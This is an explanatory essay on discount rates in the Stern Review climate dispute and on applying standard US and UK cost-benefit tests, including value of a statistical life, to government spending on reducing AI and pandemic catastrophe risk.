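# Near-term AI risk and the dispute over discounting the future

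## Discounting and the dispute over the Stern Review's rate

Discounting means giving a cost or benefit a lower value the later it falls. Governments discount whenever they weigh spending today against results in later years, as with a railway or a flood barrier. The choice of rate makes a modest difference over a few years, but over a century it can by itself decide whether the spending is worthwhile. In late 2006 that choice set off a long dispute among economists. The Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern, a former chief economist of the World Bank, led for the British government, called for strong action at once. Other economists objected that this conclusion came mostly from an unusually low discount rate.

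The same objection applies to a common argument about artificial intelligence. Some researchers think that advanced AI systems could kill most or all of humanity. Longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, have stressed the generations who would then never live. Anyone who discounts the far future steeply gives those generations little weight. Other economists and philosophers answer that the argument doesn't depend on the far future. If the catastrophe could come within the lifetimes of people now alive, they argue, governments' existing methods of appraising policies would justify large spending to prevent it. Whether that answer works depends partly on what the climate economists disagreed about.

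### Present value and the Ramsey formula

Present value is what a future amount is worth today after discounting. If lenders charge 3% a year above inflation, someone who borrows £100 today must repay £103 next year. As Ackerman (2007) explains in *Debating Climate Economics*, a report for the campaign group Friends of the Earth, £103 next year therefore has a present value of £100. Discounting at a rate r divides the future amount by 1 + r for each year of waiting, so a sum F due in t years has a present value of F / (1 + r)^t. The rates in this dispute are all real rates, meaning they are adjusted for inflation.

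Where should r come from? Most economists start from a formula that goes back to a 1928 paper on saving by Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician:

r = δ + η × g

The first term, δ (delta), is pure time preference, the part of the rate that gives less weight to later welfare only because it is later. If δ is zero, a good year of life in 2100 matters as much as an equally good year now.

The other part rests on the idea that an extra pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one, whenever they live. Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η (eta), the elasticity of marginal utility, measures how fast an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 0, a pound is worth the same to everyone. If η is 1, a pound is worth half as much to a person with twice the consumption, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. When consumption grows by g each year,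 an extra pound loses value at about η × g a year because the people who receive it are better off. Adding δ gives the full discount rate.

The economist John Quiggin illustrates η with an example in *Stern and his critics on discounting and climate change* (2007). Average world income is about $7,000 today and, on the Review's projections, about $100,000 in 2100. If η is 1 and δ is ignored, giving up $70 now is worthwhile only if it adds at least $1,000 to a person's consumption in 2100, since both sums are 1% of income. Someone who would require a gain of more than $1,000 favors a higher η.

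### What Stern put into the formula

Stern set δ at 0.1% a year and η at 1, and he expected consumption per person to grow by about 1.3% a year. This gives a discount rate of 0.1% + (1 × 1.3%) = 1.4% a year.

Stern chose the tiny δ for ethical reasons. He held that people's welfare matters equally whenever they live, except that next year's people may not exist, because a natural or man-made disaster may have wiped out humanity first. He thought this chance justified giving their welfare slightly less than full weight. He put the chance of extinction at 0.1% a year, which leaves humanity about a 90% chance of lasting a century. By the same reasoning, anyone who thinks extinction is more likely than that must raise δ. Stern included extinction in his calculations only in this way, as an outside hazard that climate policy could not change. Even Ackerman, who largely sides with him, concedes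 that Stern chose the 0.1% arbitrarily.

The British Treasury's manual for appraising policies, the Green Book, used the same formula at the time but set δ at 1.5%, η at 1 and growth at 2%. This gave a discount rate of 3.5% a year, falling in steps to 1% after 300 years. The difference in δ thus accounted for two-thirds of the gap between Stern's rate and the Treasury's. Quiggin dismisses the comparison as a debating point. He argues that promoters of public projects nearly always overstate the benefits and that the Treasury keeps its rate high partly to correct for this, so the official rate never purely reflected how much the future matters.

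### The critics' case

William Nordhaus of Yale had been modelling climate policy for some three decades when the Review appeared. In Nordhaus (2006), *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, he praised much of the document and then traced its novelty to one assumption. Stern's call for extreme immediate action, he wrote, would not survive discounting assumptions "consistent with today's market place". His reasoning was about alternatives. Capital is productive, so money that a society does not spend on cutting emissions can go into machines, education or research. If those investments return about 5% a year, a project that returns 1.4% leaves later generations poorer than they could have been, and a richer society can tighten its climate policy later. (The argument needs the society actually to invest the money, and not to spend it on itself.)

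To match a market return of that size, Nordhaus kept η at 1 and started δ at 3% a year, letting it decline to about 1% over three centuries. He chose 3% to fit the data rather than deriving it from moral theory. He argued that an economist who wants the formula to reproduce observed returns and growth can choose either δ or η, but the data then determine the other, so a low η requires a fairly high δ.

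In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), Martin Weitzman of Harvard expressed the critics' position as a "trio of twos": a δ of 2%, an η of 2 and growth of 2%, which give a discount rate of 6% a year. He presented these values as a guess at what most economists would find decent and did not defend them with citations. He also thought other mixtures leading to 6% were reasonable, such as a δ of 0% with an η of 3. He called Stern's near-zero δ a minority and paternalistic view because it overrides the preference for the present that people show when they save and invest, and he placed Stern's η of 1 at the very bottom of the range that economists favour.

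The table gives the present value of a £1,000 loss at Stern's rate, the Treasury's starting rate and Weitzman's rate, with yearly compounding.

| Years until the loss | Stern, 1.4% | Treasury, 3.5% | Weitzman, 6% | Value at 1.4% divided by value at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £870 | £709 | £558 | 1.6 |
| 25 | £706 | £423 | £233 | 3.0 |
| 50 | £499 | £179 | £54 | 9.2 |
| 100 | £249 | £32 | £3 | 84 |

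Weitzman gives the gap at a century as a factor of 100, which is what continuous compounding yields. Either way, two economists who agreed on every fact about a loss in 2107 could differ by about two orders of magnitude on what it was worth paying in 2007 to avoid it. Most of the harm from greenhouse gases lies at least that far off, so the discount rate mattered more to climate policy than nearly everything else. For a loss ten years away, one economist's figure would be only a little over 50 percent higher than the other's, a difference smaller than the ordinary uncertainty in many public projects.

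Weitzman also noticed that Stern's choice of η = 1 removes the effect of economic growth when discounting a loss that is a fixed share of income. Such a loss grows with incomes at g a year, while discounting shrinks its present value at δ + ηg. If η is exactly 1, the two growth terms cancel and only δ remains, so Stern was discounting these losses at 0.1% a year. Weitzman gives the example of paying 1% of income now to prevent a 5% loss in a hundred years. The benefits are 4.5 times the cost on Stern's inputs and about a tenth of it on Weitzman's.

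Nordhaus pushed the cancellation to an extreme in the version of his critique that the *Journal of Economic Literature* published in 2007. Imagine that scientists find a "wrinkle" in the climate system which will cost 0.1% of consumption every year from 2200 onwards, for ever, and nothing before then. On Stern's inputs, Nordhaus calculated, people today should be willing to give up as much as 56% of one year's world consumption to remove it. The figure is easy to check. With a δ of 0.1%, all the years after 2200 together carry as much weight as about 820 years of the present. A loss of 0.1% in each of them adds up to 0.82 on the logarithmic scale that an η of 1 implies, and cutting a single year's consumption by 56% costs the same 0.82. At the Treasury's δ of 1.5%, the justified payment falls below 0.4% of a year's consumption. (Nordhaus's 2006 draft had a wrinkle a tenth as large and a payment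 of 15%, or about $7 trillion.)

He thought the result absurd, and most readers will be inclined to agree. But some of the absurdity may come from the example's assumption that scientists could know about a tiny loss two centuries away and that it would last for ever. Quiggin acknowledges the underlying worry. He says the most plausible criticism of low rates is that they oblige governments to weigh developments more than a century away, about which they can know very little. But he takes this as a limit of cost-benefit analysis on such questions, not as a reason to care less about the people concerned.

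Partha Dasgupta of Cambridge objected to the Review's η rather than its δ. In Dasgupta (2006), *Accounting for well-being*, he had "little problem" with a δ of 0.1% and agreed that nobody should discount people's well-being merely because they live later. But he found an η of 1 deeply unsatisfactory. He argued that it amounts to caring little about how well-being is distributed among people, and that it would have the present generation spend heavily on successors who will probably be much richer.

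He tested Stern's inputs in a model economy without uncertainty in which every investment returns 4% a year. People there should keep shifting consumption into the future until its growth rate, g, satisfies the formula. Here 4% = 0.1% + (1 × g), so g is 3.9%, and the stock of capital must grow at 3.9% too. Because that stock yields an income of 4% of its value, the present generation ought to save 3.9/4 of its income, or 97.5%. British saving at the time was about 15% of income. With an η of 3, the same calculation gives 32.5%, which is high but no longer ludicrous.

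Dasgupta criticized Stern for not showing how much his answer changed with η. He did not claim that a higher η would always weaken the case for climate action. A high η also means a strong aversion to risk, so if a climate disaster could leave later people poorer than people are now, a higher η could justify more spending.

### How Stern and his defenders answered

Stern defended his choice of δ. He replied that people who use 1.5% a year are telling their grandchildren that their lives count for about half as much, simply because they live fifty years later. The economist Brad DeLong pointed out that at Nordhaus's initial 3%, someone born in 1970 counts for twice as much as someone born in 1995, who counts for twice as much as someone born in 2020.

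Not all philosophical views support Stern, however. In *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, Beckerman and Hepburn (2007) criticize him for neglecting agent-relative ethics, a tradition they trace to David Hume, which holds that people may rightly care more for those close to them. They think this view is closer to what most people around the world believe, and it permits some discounting of later generations' welfare. Stern's equal weighting of generations is a respectable position, which Ramsey shared, but it is an ethical premise that the critics were entitled to reject.

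Stern's defenders had a better argument on market returns, because there is no single market return. Quiggin puts the historical real return on American shares at about 7% a year and on government bonds at about 1%. Standard theory, with ordinary values of η, cannot explain a gap anywhere near that size, a problem economists call the equity premium puzzle. Nordhaus's rate is close to the return on risky capital. If the right comparison is the safe rate, which Quiggin puts at 1% to 2%, then with growth also at 1% to 2% and an η of 1, the formula gives a δ of about zero, and Stern's numbers fit the market well enough. So market returns cannot settle the dispute without a reason for choosing one return over another. In *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change*, Stern (2013) accused many participants in the debate of serious errors in applying standard discounting, partly because they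 overlooked problems with market information.

DeLong also answered Dasgupta's saving example, pointing out that the 97.5% saving rate appears only because the model economy has no technical progress, so saving is the sole source of growth. Better technology drives most growth in real economies, and once a model includes it, Stern's inputs imply believable saving rates. Quiggin added that if people could invest without limit at a riskless 4%, safe bonds would also pay 4%, but they pay far less.

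Neither reply fully settles how much richer people should give up for poorer ones. Stern was more flexible on this question and was willing to consider a higher η, though not the range of 2 to 4 that Ackerman attributes to Dasgupta. He observed that anyone who holds such values should also favour very radical redistribution from rich to poor today, which few of his critics were proposing.

The critics were right that the discount rate drove the size of Stern's estimate, but it is much less clear that it also decided whether to act. When Nordhaus changed only the discounting in his own climate model, the estimated harm from an extra ton of carbon rose from under $20 to $159. The Review's figure was $311, so the rate explains a great deal of the difference but not all of it. Stern's team raised δ to 1.5% in one run and η to 2 in another. Each change alone cut the estimated cost of climate change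 by about 70%, but the remaining cost still exceeded the cost of preventing it. Ackerman reports that the economist Kenneth Arrow, using an η of 2 and the Review's more pessimistic warming scenario, found Stern's policy worthwhile for any δ below 8.5%, far above any value proposed in the debate.

### Did later surveys narrow the gap?

In 2001, five years before the Review, Weitzman asked economists in general what real rate they would use for climate projects. The average answer was 4% and the median 3%. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2015) reported a more careful survey in *Discounting disentangled*. They identified 627 scholars who had published on discounting in leading economics journals and received 197 responses. They asked about each component of the formula separately, and for the overall rate each expert would recommend to an international body for public projects with effects more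 than a century ahead.

The average recommendation was 2.25% and the median 2%. Individual recommendations ranged from 0% to 10%, but the experts also gave the range of rates they found acceptable, and for 92% of them it included some rate between 1% and 3%. In the journal version, also titled *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018), more than three-quarters found 2% acceptable. Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, later found strong support for 2% among philosophers who work on discounting, though only 29 took part, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*.

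At 2%, a £1,000 loss a century away has a present value of £138. That is a little over half of Stern's £249 and nearly fifty times Weitzman's £3. Expert opinion on the overall rate is therefore now much closer to Stern than to the "trio of twos". The apparent fall since 2001 is uncertain, because Weitzman asked a general audience of economists an ambiguous question, while Drupp and colleagues asked specialists for a risk-free rate.

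The experts roughly agree on the discount rate, but much less on the reasons for it. They have not converged on δ. Zero was the most common answer, the median was 0.5% and the average 1.1%, and Drupp and colleagues conclude that their results do not support the UN climate panel's claim of a broad consensus on a zero or near-zero value. Most of the experts did not recommend the rate implied by their own δ, η and growth forecast. The implied rates averaged 3.48%, well above the 2.25% they recommended, and many cited uncertainty or ethical considerations that the simple formula omits. On average, they said governments should give 62% of the weight to ethics and the rest to market forecasts.

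### Three premises that people run together

Critics and admirers alike often describe Stern as a man with a low discount rate who cared about future generations. That description contains three claims which a person can hold separately: that δ is low, that the overall rate r is low, and that people not yet born count. Writing out what an economist in this tradition adds up makes the separation visible:

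W = Σ over years t of (1 + δ)^(−t) × Σ over people i in P(t) of u(c)

Here W is total welfare, c is what person i consumes in year t, and u converts consumption into welfare. η measures how quickly the welfare gained from extra consumption falls as consumption rises. P(t) is the set of people the economist chooses to count in year t. The overall rate r is not in the formula because it is derived from δ, η and the growth of consumption.

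A low δ does not guarantee a low r. Dasgupta accepted Stern's δ, but with an η between 2 and 4 and Stern's growth forecast, the formula gives a rate between 2.7% and 5.3%. The rate can also be low when δ is higher. If the economy has stopped growing, the second term is zero, and the Treasury's δ of 1.5% gives a rate of 1.5%, almost the same as Stern's. If people are getting poorer, the rate can fall below zero.

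Inconsistent terminology has added to the confusion. Quiggin points out that two popular writers, Bjørn Lomborg and David Leonhardt, treat δ as though it were the whole discount rate. Nordhaus uses "social discount rate" for δ alone, which is how he could call Stern's rate near zero, while Drupp and colleagues use the same phrase for r. Stern's r, the rate applied to money, was clearly above zero. Quiggin calculates that at 2.1%, the top of the range he derives from the Review's growth scenarios, a dollar a year for a million years is worth a little under $50 today.

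Whether to count people not yet born is a decision about P(t), not about δ or r. Nordhaus counted them, but his δ of 3% gave their welfare less weight the later they lived. Someone else might leave them out and still set δ at zero, because she sees no reason why a living person's welfare should matter less at seventy than at thirty. Quiggin points out that generations overlap, so a δ above zero also disadvantages young people who are already alive. A δ of 3% cuts the weight of a five-year-old's welfare at fifty-five to less than a quarter, while Stern's 0.1% leaves it at 95%. A government that cared only about its living citizens would still have to choose between those two rates, and the higher one would disadvantage the youngest most.

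## The argument that AI risk passes an ordinary cost-benefit test

Several writers have argued that the danger from advanced AI is close enough to justify large spending even by a government that cares only about its living citizens and discounts at 6% or 7% a year. Their argument, the present-generation case, goes like this:

1. There is a real chance that, within the next few decades, advanced AI will cause a catastrophe that kills most of the people now alive.
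2. Governments can lower that chance by a worthwhile amount if they pay for suitable measures, such as research on keeping AI systems under human control.
3. Governments already put a money value on small cuts in their citizens' risk of death. They approve a safety measure when its benefits, at that value and at the official discount rate, exceed its cost.
4. By the same method, a lower chance of an AI catastrophe is worth more to citizens now alive than the measures would cost.

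Conclusion: a government that applied its usual test to AI would pay for the measures, even if it gave no weight to future generations.

Most of the doubt concerns the forecasts of how likely the catastrophe is and how much spending can reduce the risk. Governments' methods for appraising roads and drugs are documented, and comparing benefit with cost is arithmetic.

Stern's case for heavy spending on climate change relied on a near-zero δ, a low overall discount rate and the welfare of people not yet born, who would suffer most of the harm. The present-generation case for reducing AI risk needs none of these. It counts only living people, and it can tolerate a high overall rate because the loss would come soon. Even at 7% a year, £1,000 due in ten years is worth £508 today. Nobody has to choose δ on ethical grounds, because the money value of safety comes from what people will pay to lower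 their own risk of dying. For example, the extra wages a worker demands for a dangerous job already reflect how much his later years matter to him.

The argument is meant for people who accept none of Stern's premises, though someone who accepts all of them can accept it too and will think the case even stronger.

### Where the argument came from

The idea is older than the current concern about AI. Richard Posner, an American federal judge known for applying economics to law, used cost-benefit analysis on catastrophic risks in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. Jason Matheny's 2007 paper *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* doesn't belong with the present-generation case, though it is sometimes grouped there. It counts future people among the beneficiaries, a step that a critic of Stern could reject, and then compares the result with the cost-effectiveness thresholds of standard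 cost-benefit analysis.

In 2015 Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophes, argued that people can justify more effort against such threats without appealing to benefits in the far future, though he allowed that the far future could still inspire people. The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar point to a wider audience in a 2022 post, *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. He thought the two ways of talking about AI seldom led to different actions, and that most people would find the threat to their own lives more persuasive than a philosophy about distant generations. He told readers under about fifty that AI could kill them and everyone they know.

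Alexander's argument was mainly about persuasion. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley for the volume *Essays on Longtermism*, is the fullest attempt to test it with governments' own method, cost-benefit analysis. Shulman, who works on catastrophic risks, and Thornley, a philosopher, are both sympathetic to longtermism. They also claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would cut existential risk almost as much as a longtermist policy would, but their calculation doesn't rely on that claim.

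### From a 17% risk to 1% for each American

Shulman and Thornley begin by estimating the risk of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They consider catastrophes caused by AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. No such event has ever happened, so they rely on published estimates rather than historical frequencies, mostly those of the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Over the next hundred years, Ord gives a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. He gets the AI figure by multiplying a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives.

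If the three dangers are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, so the chance that at least one occurs is about 17%. If the risk is also the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% per decade, because ten decades at that level leave an 83% chance of escaping all three.

The world's population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so an event that kills 5 billion people before then would kill at least five in every nine. If Americans are as exposed as everyone else, each American's risk of dying in such an event over the decade is at least 5/9 × 1.85%, or 1.03%. About 6% of living Americans will die of something else first, which brings the average to roughly 1%. Shulman and Thornley say this is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. Based on the 41,000 annual road deaths they cite, it is closer to eight times.

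Some of these steps favor the argument. Ord's 10% covers any permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, including AI catastrophes that people might survive under the control of machines or a few rulers. Shulman and Thornley treat every such catastrophe as killing 5 billion people. They do the same with every full-scale nuclear war, although Shulman's estimate of the deaths from nuclear winter is lower than the 5.5 billion in the study they cite. They underestimate the risk from pandemics by leaving out those that would kill billions without ending humanity's prospects. They also admit that the worst danger from AI may be more than ten years away, in which case they assign too much of the risk to this decade.

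A cost-benefit test values the cut in risk whatever the starting level, so the 17% doesn't enter the calculation. The 17% only helps to make the cut believable, since 0.1 percentage points (pp) is about one-eighteenth of a decade's risk of 1.85%.

### What the package costs and what it is worth

Shulman and Thornley next list measures for the US government to fund over ten years. For AI, they want research on making powerful systems do what their developers intend and on understanding how such systems work internally, as well as work on the norms and institutions that should govern them. Most of the other measures address biological threats and include prototype vaccines, protective equipment, safer laboratories, and a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that would test rivers and wastewater for genetic traces of new pathogens.

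| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic and biodefence programme in the Biden administration's 2023 budget, extended from five years to ten | $176.4 billion |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory covering the US | $122.4 billion |
| Larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | up to $10 billion |
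| Total | $319.6 billion |

Shulman and Thornley round this up to a cost of less than $400 billion. They also assume that the package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. To defend that second number, they ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of possible worlds that fit everything we know about ours. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of those worlds. They call this a low bar, but it is a judgement, and they concede that they lack the space to defend it fully.

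The value of a statistical life (VSL) is used to convert a reduction in risk into money. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average, so the VSL is $7 million. American agencies estimate it mainly from the extra wages workers receive for risky jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people directly what they would pay. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

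The table follows the calculation through, first on Shulman and Thornley's deliberately cautious inputs and then on the ones they consider more reasonable.

| Step | Cautious inputs | More reasonable inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade | 0.1 pp | 0.5 pp |
| Cut in each American's risk of death (at least 5/9 of that) | 0.055 pp | 0.28 pp |
| Expected American lives saved, out of 330 million people | 181,500 | about 917,000 |
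| VSL | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Value if the benefit came at once | $1.27 trillion | $10.8 trillion |
| Discount rate, with the benefit ten years away | 7% | 3% |
| Present value | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit for each dollar, at a cost of $400 billion | $1.60 | $20 |

In the cautious version, the cost is about $1,210 per American and the benefit is worth about $1,960. Most of the gap between the two columns comes from the larger cut in risk, which multiplies the benefit by five. The higher VSL multiplies it by 1.7 and the lower discount rate by less than 1.5.

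The $646 billion still includes the benefit to children who will be born between now and the end of the decade. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans alive in 2025. Taking 80% of $646 billion gives $517 billion, which is still more than the cost. Counting lives instead of life-years would have removed less than 20%, because small children have nearly all their years ahead of them and so account for a larger share of the life-years than of the lives.

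Several other choices push the cautious figure down. Shulman and Thornley count the whole cost on the first day and the whole benefit on the last, although some of the prevented catastrophes would have come sooner. They leave out disasters that kill fewer than 5 billion people and count no loss except death. They add nothing for how unpleasant it is to die by famine or plague, though British and American officials have, for a similar reason, recommended placing a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer than deaths from accidents. They also keep the VSL fixed for ten years, although people usually pay more for safety as they grow richer. A parallel calculation with quality-adjusted life years, the unit of health economics, gives a lower figure of $412 billion, which still covers the cost.

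The cautious inputs do not guard against the 0.1 pp risk reduction being too high. With those inputs, the package would fail the test if it cut the risk by less than 0.062 pp, and nobody can measure whether the reduction would be above or below that threshold.

### How much of this is about AI?

About $300 billion of the $320 billion is for biosecurity, and roughly 3% of the total is for AI. The package could therefore pass the test even if the AI spending achieved nothing, because biosecurity might deliver the entire 0.1 pp reduction in risk.

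The biological measures can also be justified by past pandemics. Shulman and Thornley point out that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and that pandemics as bad as that have occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. A sceptic about extinction could accept this reasoning, because it starts from something that has happened. There is no comparable past AI disaster, so the argument for AI spending has to rest on forecasts.

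AI spending therefore needs a separate test, which we can construct from Shulman and Thornley's figures. On their cautious inputs, cutting risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion to Americans, so $10 billion of AI spending breaks even if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by about 0.00155 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. Counting only living Americans raises the break-even reduction to about 0.0019 percentage points, while using a value of a statistical life of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3% lowers it to about 0.0006.

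That cut is very small compared with the risk that Shulman and Thornley assume. Ord's estimate of 10% over a century comes to about 1.05% per decade, and the programme would have to remove only 1/680 of that. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower than Ord does could still agree that the programme passes a cost-benefit test.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe this decade | Share of it that $10 billion must remove to break even |
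|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.01% | 15% |
| 0.001% | impossible, since the whole risk is below the break-even point |

So the argument does not work for everyone. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade at 1 in 100,000 should reject the programme, even if the research would remove the danger completely. But if they put the chance at 1 in 1,000, they need only modest confidence in safety research to support it.

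The small break-even figure also depends on the $10 billion covering only research and governance work. It excludes the cost of slowing AI down or keeping useful systems off the market, which could be far more than $10 billion. Shulman and Thornley recognise such costs when they write that very cautious regulation might deprive people now alive of better goods and cures for diseases. When a policy delays AI, the same test has to count those losses as costs.

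Shulman and Thornley put all spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year when they wrote. Their programme would cost about $1 billion a year, or $3 for each American. The low starting point helps their case, because the first researchers on a neglected problem usually find more to do than later ones. For the same reason, their result doesn't imply that $1 trillion would buy a hundred times as much safety as $10 billion.

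### What "ordinary" means in American law

The argument is appealing because it requires nothing new of governments, so their current practice matters. Since the Reagan administration, American presidents have required federal agencies to carry out cost-benefit analyses of major regulations. Courts have struck down rules when an agency paid too little attention to the results. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court indicated that agencies may not impose costs that significantly exceed the benefits.

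The second Trump administration set out to cut regulation sharply but kept this test. The White House's Office of Management and Budget oversees the test, and its *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) still requires agencies to make a reasoned finding that a regulation's benefits justify its costs before issuing it.

OMB sets the discount rates in Circular A-4. The 2003 version advised agencies to report results at both 7% and 3%, the National Law Review explains. The higher rate represents what the money would have earned in private investment, and the lower one represents how consumers trade present spending against later spending. Nordhaus and Quiggin disagree over the same question of which market return to use.

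In November 2023, OMB under President Biden replaced its pair of discount rates with a single rate of 2%. It also set lower rates for distant effects, such as 1.1% for those between 2164 and 2172. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, agencies applied the new version to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025.

The 2023 circular lasted only weeks beyond that. Executive Order 14192, which President Trump signed on 31 January 2025, instructed OMB's director to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version (White House, 2025). OMB did so in February, restoring the 3% and 7% rates. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a research group that monitors federal environmental policy, reports in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* that the Environmental Protection Agency has told its staff to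 change the discount rate they use in a tool called COBRA, in line with the order.

Those rules apply to regulations, but most of Shulman and Thornley's package is public spending. OMB's companion document for federal programmes is Circular A-94. In April 2025, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) also replaced the 2023 text of that circular with the 1992 version, which set a base discount rate of 7%.

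The return of the old discount rates changes little for the argument about AI, because Shulman and Thornley used 7% for their cautious figure. Calling the test "ordinary" is still a slight stretch, since Congress decides what to spend and no law obliges it to fund every programme that passes a cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley are asking the government to apply a practice from regulation to a kind of danger for which officials have seldom used it.

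### The British rate after 2026

In the 2026 Budget, Britain's Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed a cut in the Treasury's headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3%, the University of York (2026) reported in November. The cut followed *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review that the Treasury commissioned from the economists Freeman and Groom (2026).

Freeman and Groom break the old Green Book's 3.5% discount rate into 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth and 1% for catastrophic risk. The Treasury's δ of 1.5% in the Stern dispute combined time preference and catastrophic risk. The Treasury had therefore allowed for catastrophe in its discount rate, much as Stern did, whereas Shulman and Thornley treat it as something a government can reduce. An appraisal of their package under the old Green Book would have included the 1% allowance for catastrophic risk when discounting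 the benefits of preventing a catastrophe.

The new 3% is made up differently, with a risk-free rate of 2% plus 1% for systematic risk. Freeman and Groom calculate a risk-free rate of 1.875% from a δ of 0.5%, an η of 1.25 and growth of 1.5%, less half a percentage point for the chance of rare economic disasters. They round this to 2% after comparing it with government bond yields, foreign guidelines and a survey. The median in the expert survey by Drupp and colleagues was also 2%, and OMB chose the same figure in 2023. The 1% for systematic risk is added because most public projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is doing well, which is when people need them least.

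A project that pays off most in a disaster should be discounted at a lower rate. Freeman and Groom propose 1.5% for what they call social insurance, meaning public measures against severe risks to all of society, such as pandemic preparedness and protection against the largest terrorist attacks. Measures against an AI catastrophe seem to fit this description, though less well if dangerous AI arrives during an economic boom. The proposal is not automatically policy. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

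British practice has also long given health its own discount rate, 1.5%, on the argument that a year of good health doesn't lose value as people grow richer. Freeman and Groom would drop this exception and instead let the money value of health rise over time. They say that a rise of 2% a year would give practically the same result as before.

The next table applies each of these official rates to Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate of the benefit, $1.27 trillion in ten years. The British rates are included for comparison, since the lives at stake are American.

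| Rate | Status | Present value | Break-even cut in risk for $10 billion of AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | US, higher rate in the 2003 circular, in force again since 2025 | $646 billion | 0.00155 pp |
| 3.5% | UK headline rate before the 2026 Budget | $901 billion | 0.00111 pp |
| 3% | US, lower rate in the 2003 circular; UK headline rate after the 2026 Budget | $945 billion | 0.00106 pp |
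| 2% | US, 2023 circular, which OMB revoked in 2025 | $1,042 billion | 0.00096 pp |
| 1.5% | Freeman and Groom's proposed UK rate for social insurance | $1,095 billion | 0.00091 pp |

Over ten years, the discount rate is among the least important numbers in the calculation. The lowest rate gives a present value 1.7 times that of the highest. The Department of Transportation's VSL range, from $7 million to $16.5 million, changes the result by more than that, and a cut of 0.5 pp gives a present value five times that of a cut of 0.1 pp.

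### Whose lives the test counts

All these figures leave out 96% of the people the spending would protect. Cutting the risk of an event that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives in expectation, 181,500 of them American. Shulman and Thornley count only the American lives to show that the case succeeds even for a government that considers only its own citizens.

The missing benefit is harder to value in money. If the American VSL applied everywhere, the world's gain would be about 27 times the American gain. But the VSL is lower in poorer countries, where people can pay less for safety. If it were proportional to income, the United States would receive about a quarter of the total gain, since it produces roughly a quarter of the world's output. Even then, the world would gain about $4 for every $1 in an American calculation.

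OMB has also changed its position on effects abroad. Under the 2003 circular, analysts focus on effects on US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. OMB's 2023 revision gave more room to global effects and, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*, explained when agencies could consider them. The 2003 circular is back in force, and so is its national focus. This choice can matter a lot in climate policy. The Biden administration included harm to foreigners in its estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, which changed the balance of costs and benefits for decisions such as how to regulate power plants.

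Counting only national benefits is a problem because a lower risk of catastrophe benefits every country. Each government compares its own share of the benefit with the full cost, and each would prefer another to pay. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On the cautious inputs, the United States would gain $646 billion, so it should refuse to fund the measure alone, but a group of countries that split the cost would each gain more than they paid.

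Smaller countries reach that point much sooner. For a country of 5 million people who are as rich as Americans, a 0.1 pp cut in risk is worth about $9.8 billion, so spending $10 billion on AI safety would fail its national test even if it achieved the whole cut. The same programme would pass for the United States with a sixty-fourth of that effect. If sixty-six such countries replaced the United States, each would reject the programme, and their combined population would be no safer.

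Free-riding is a limited problem for a research budget of $10 billion, since one large country has enough at stake to pay for all of it. The others can benefit without contributing, which may be unfair but doesn't stop the research. Shulman and Thornley suggest that the United States could use the benefit to foreigners as a reason for them to share the cost. They see a similar obstacle among individuals, since nearly everyone would be better off in a safer world, but a person who campaigns for one bears much of the burden and receives a tiny share of the benefit. Politicians have little incentive to take up the cause for much the same reason, which may explain why governments haven't already funded research that passes their own cost-benefit test.

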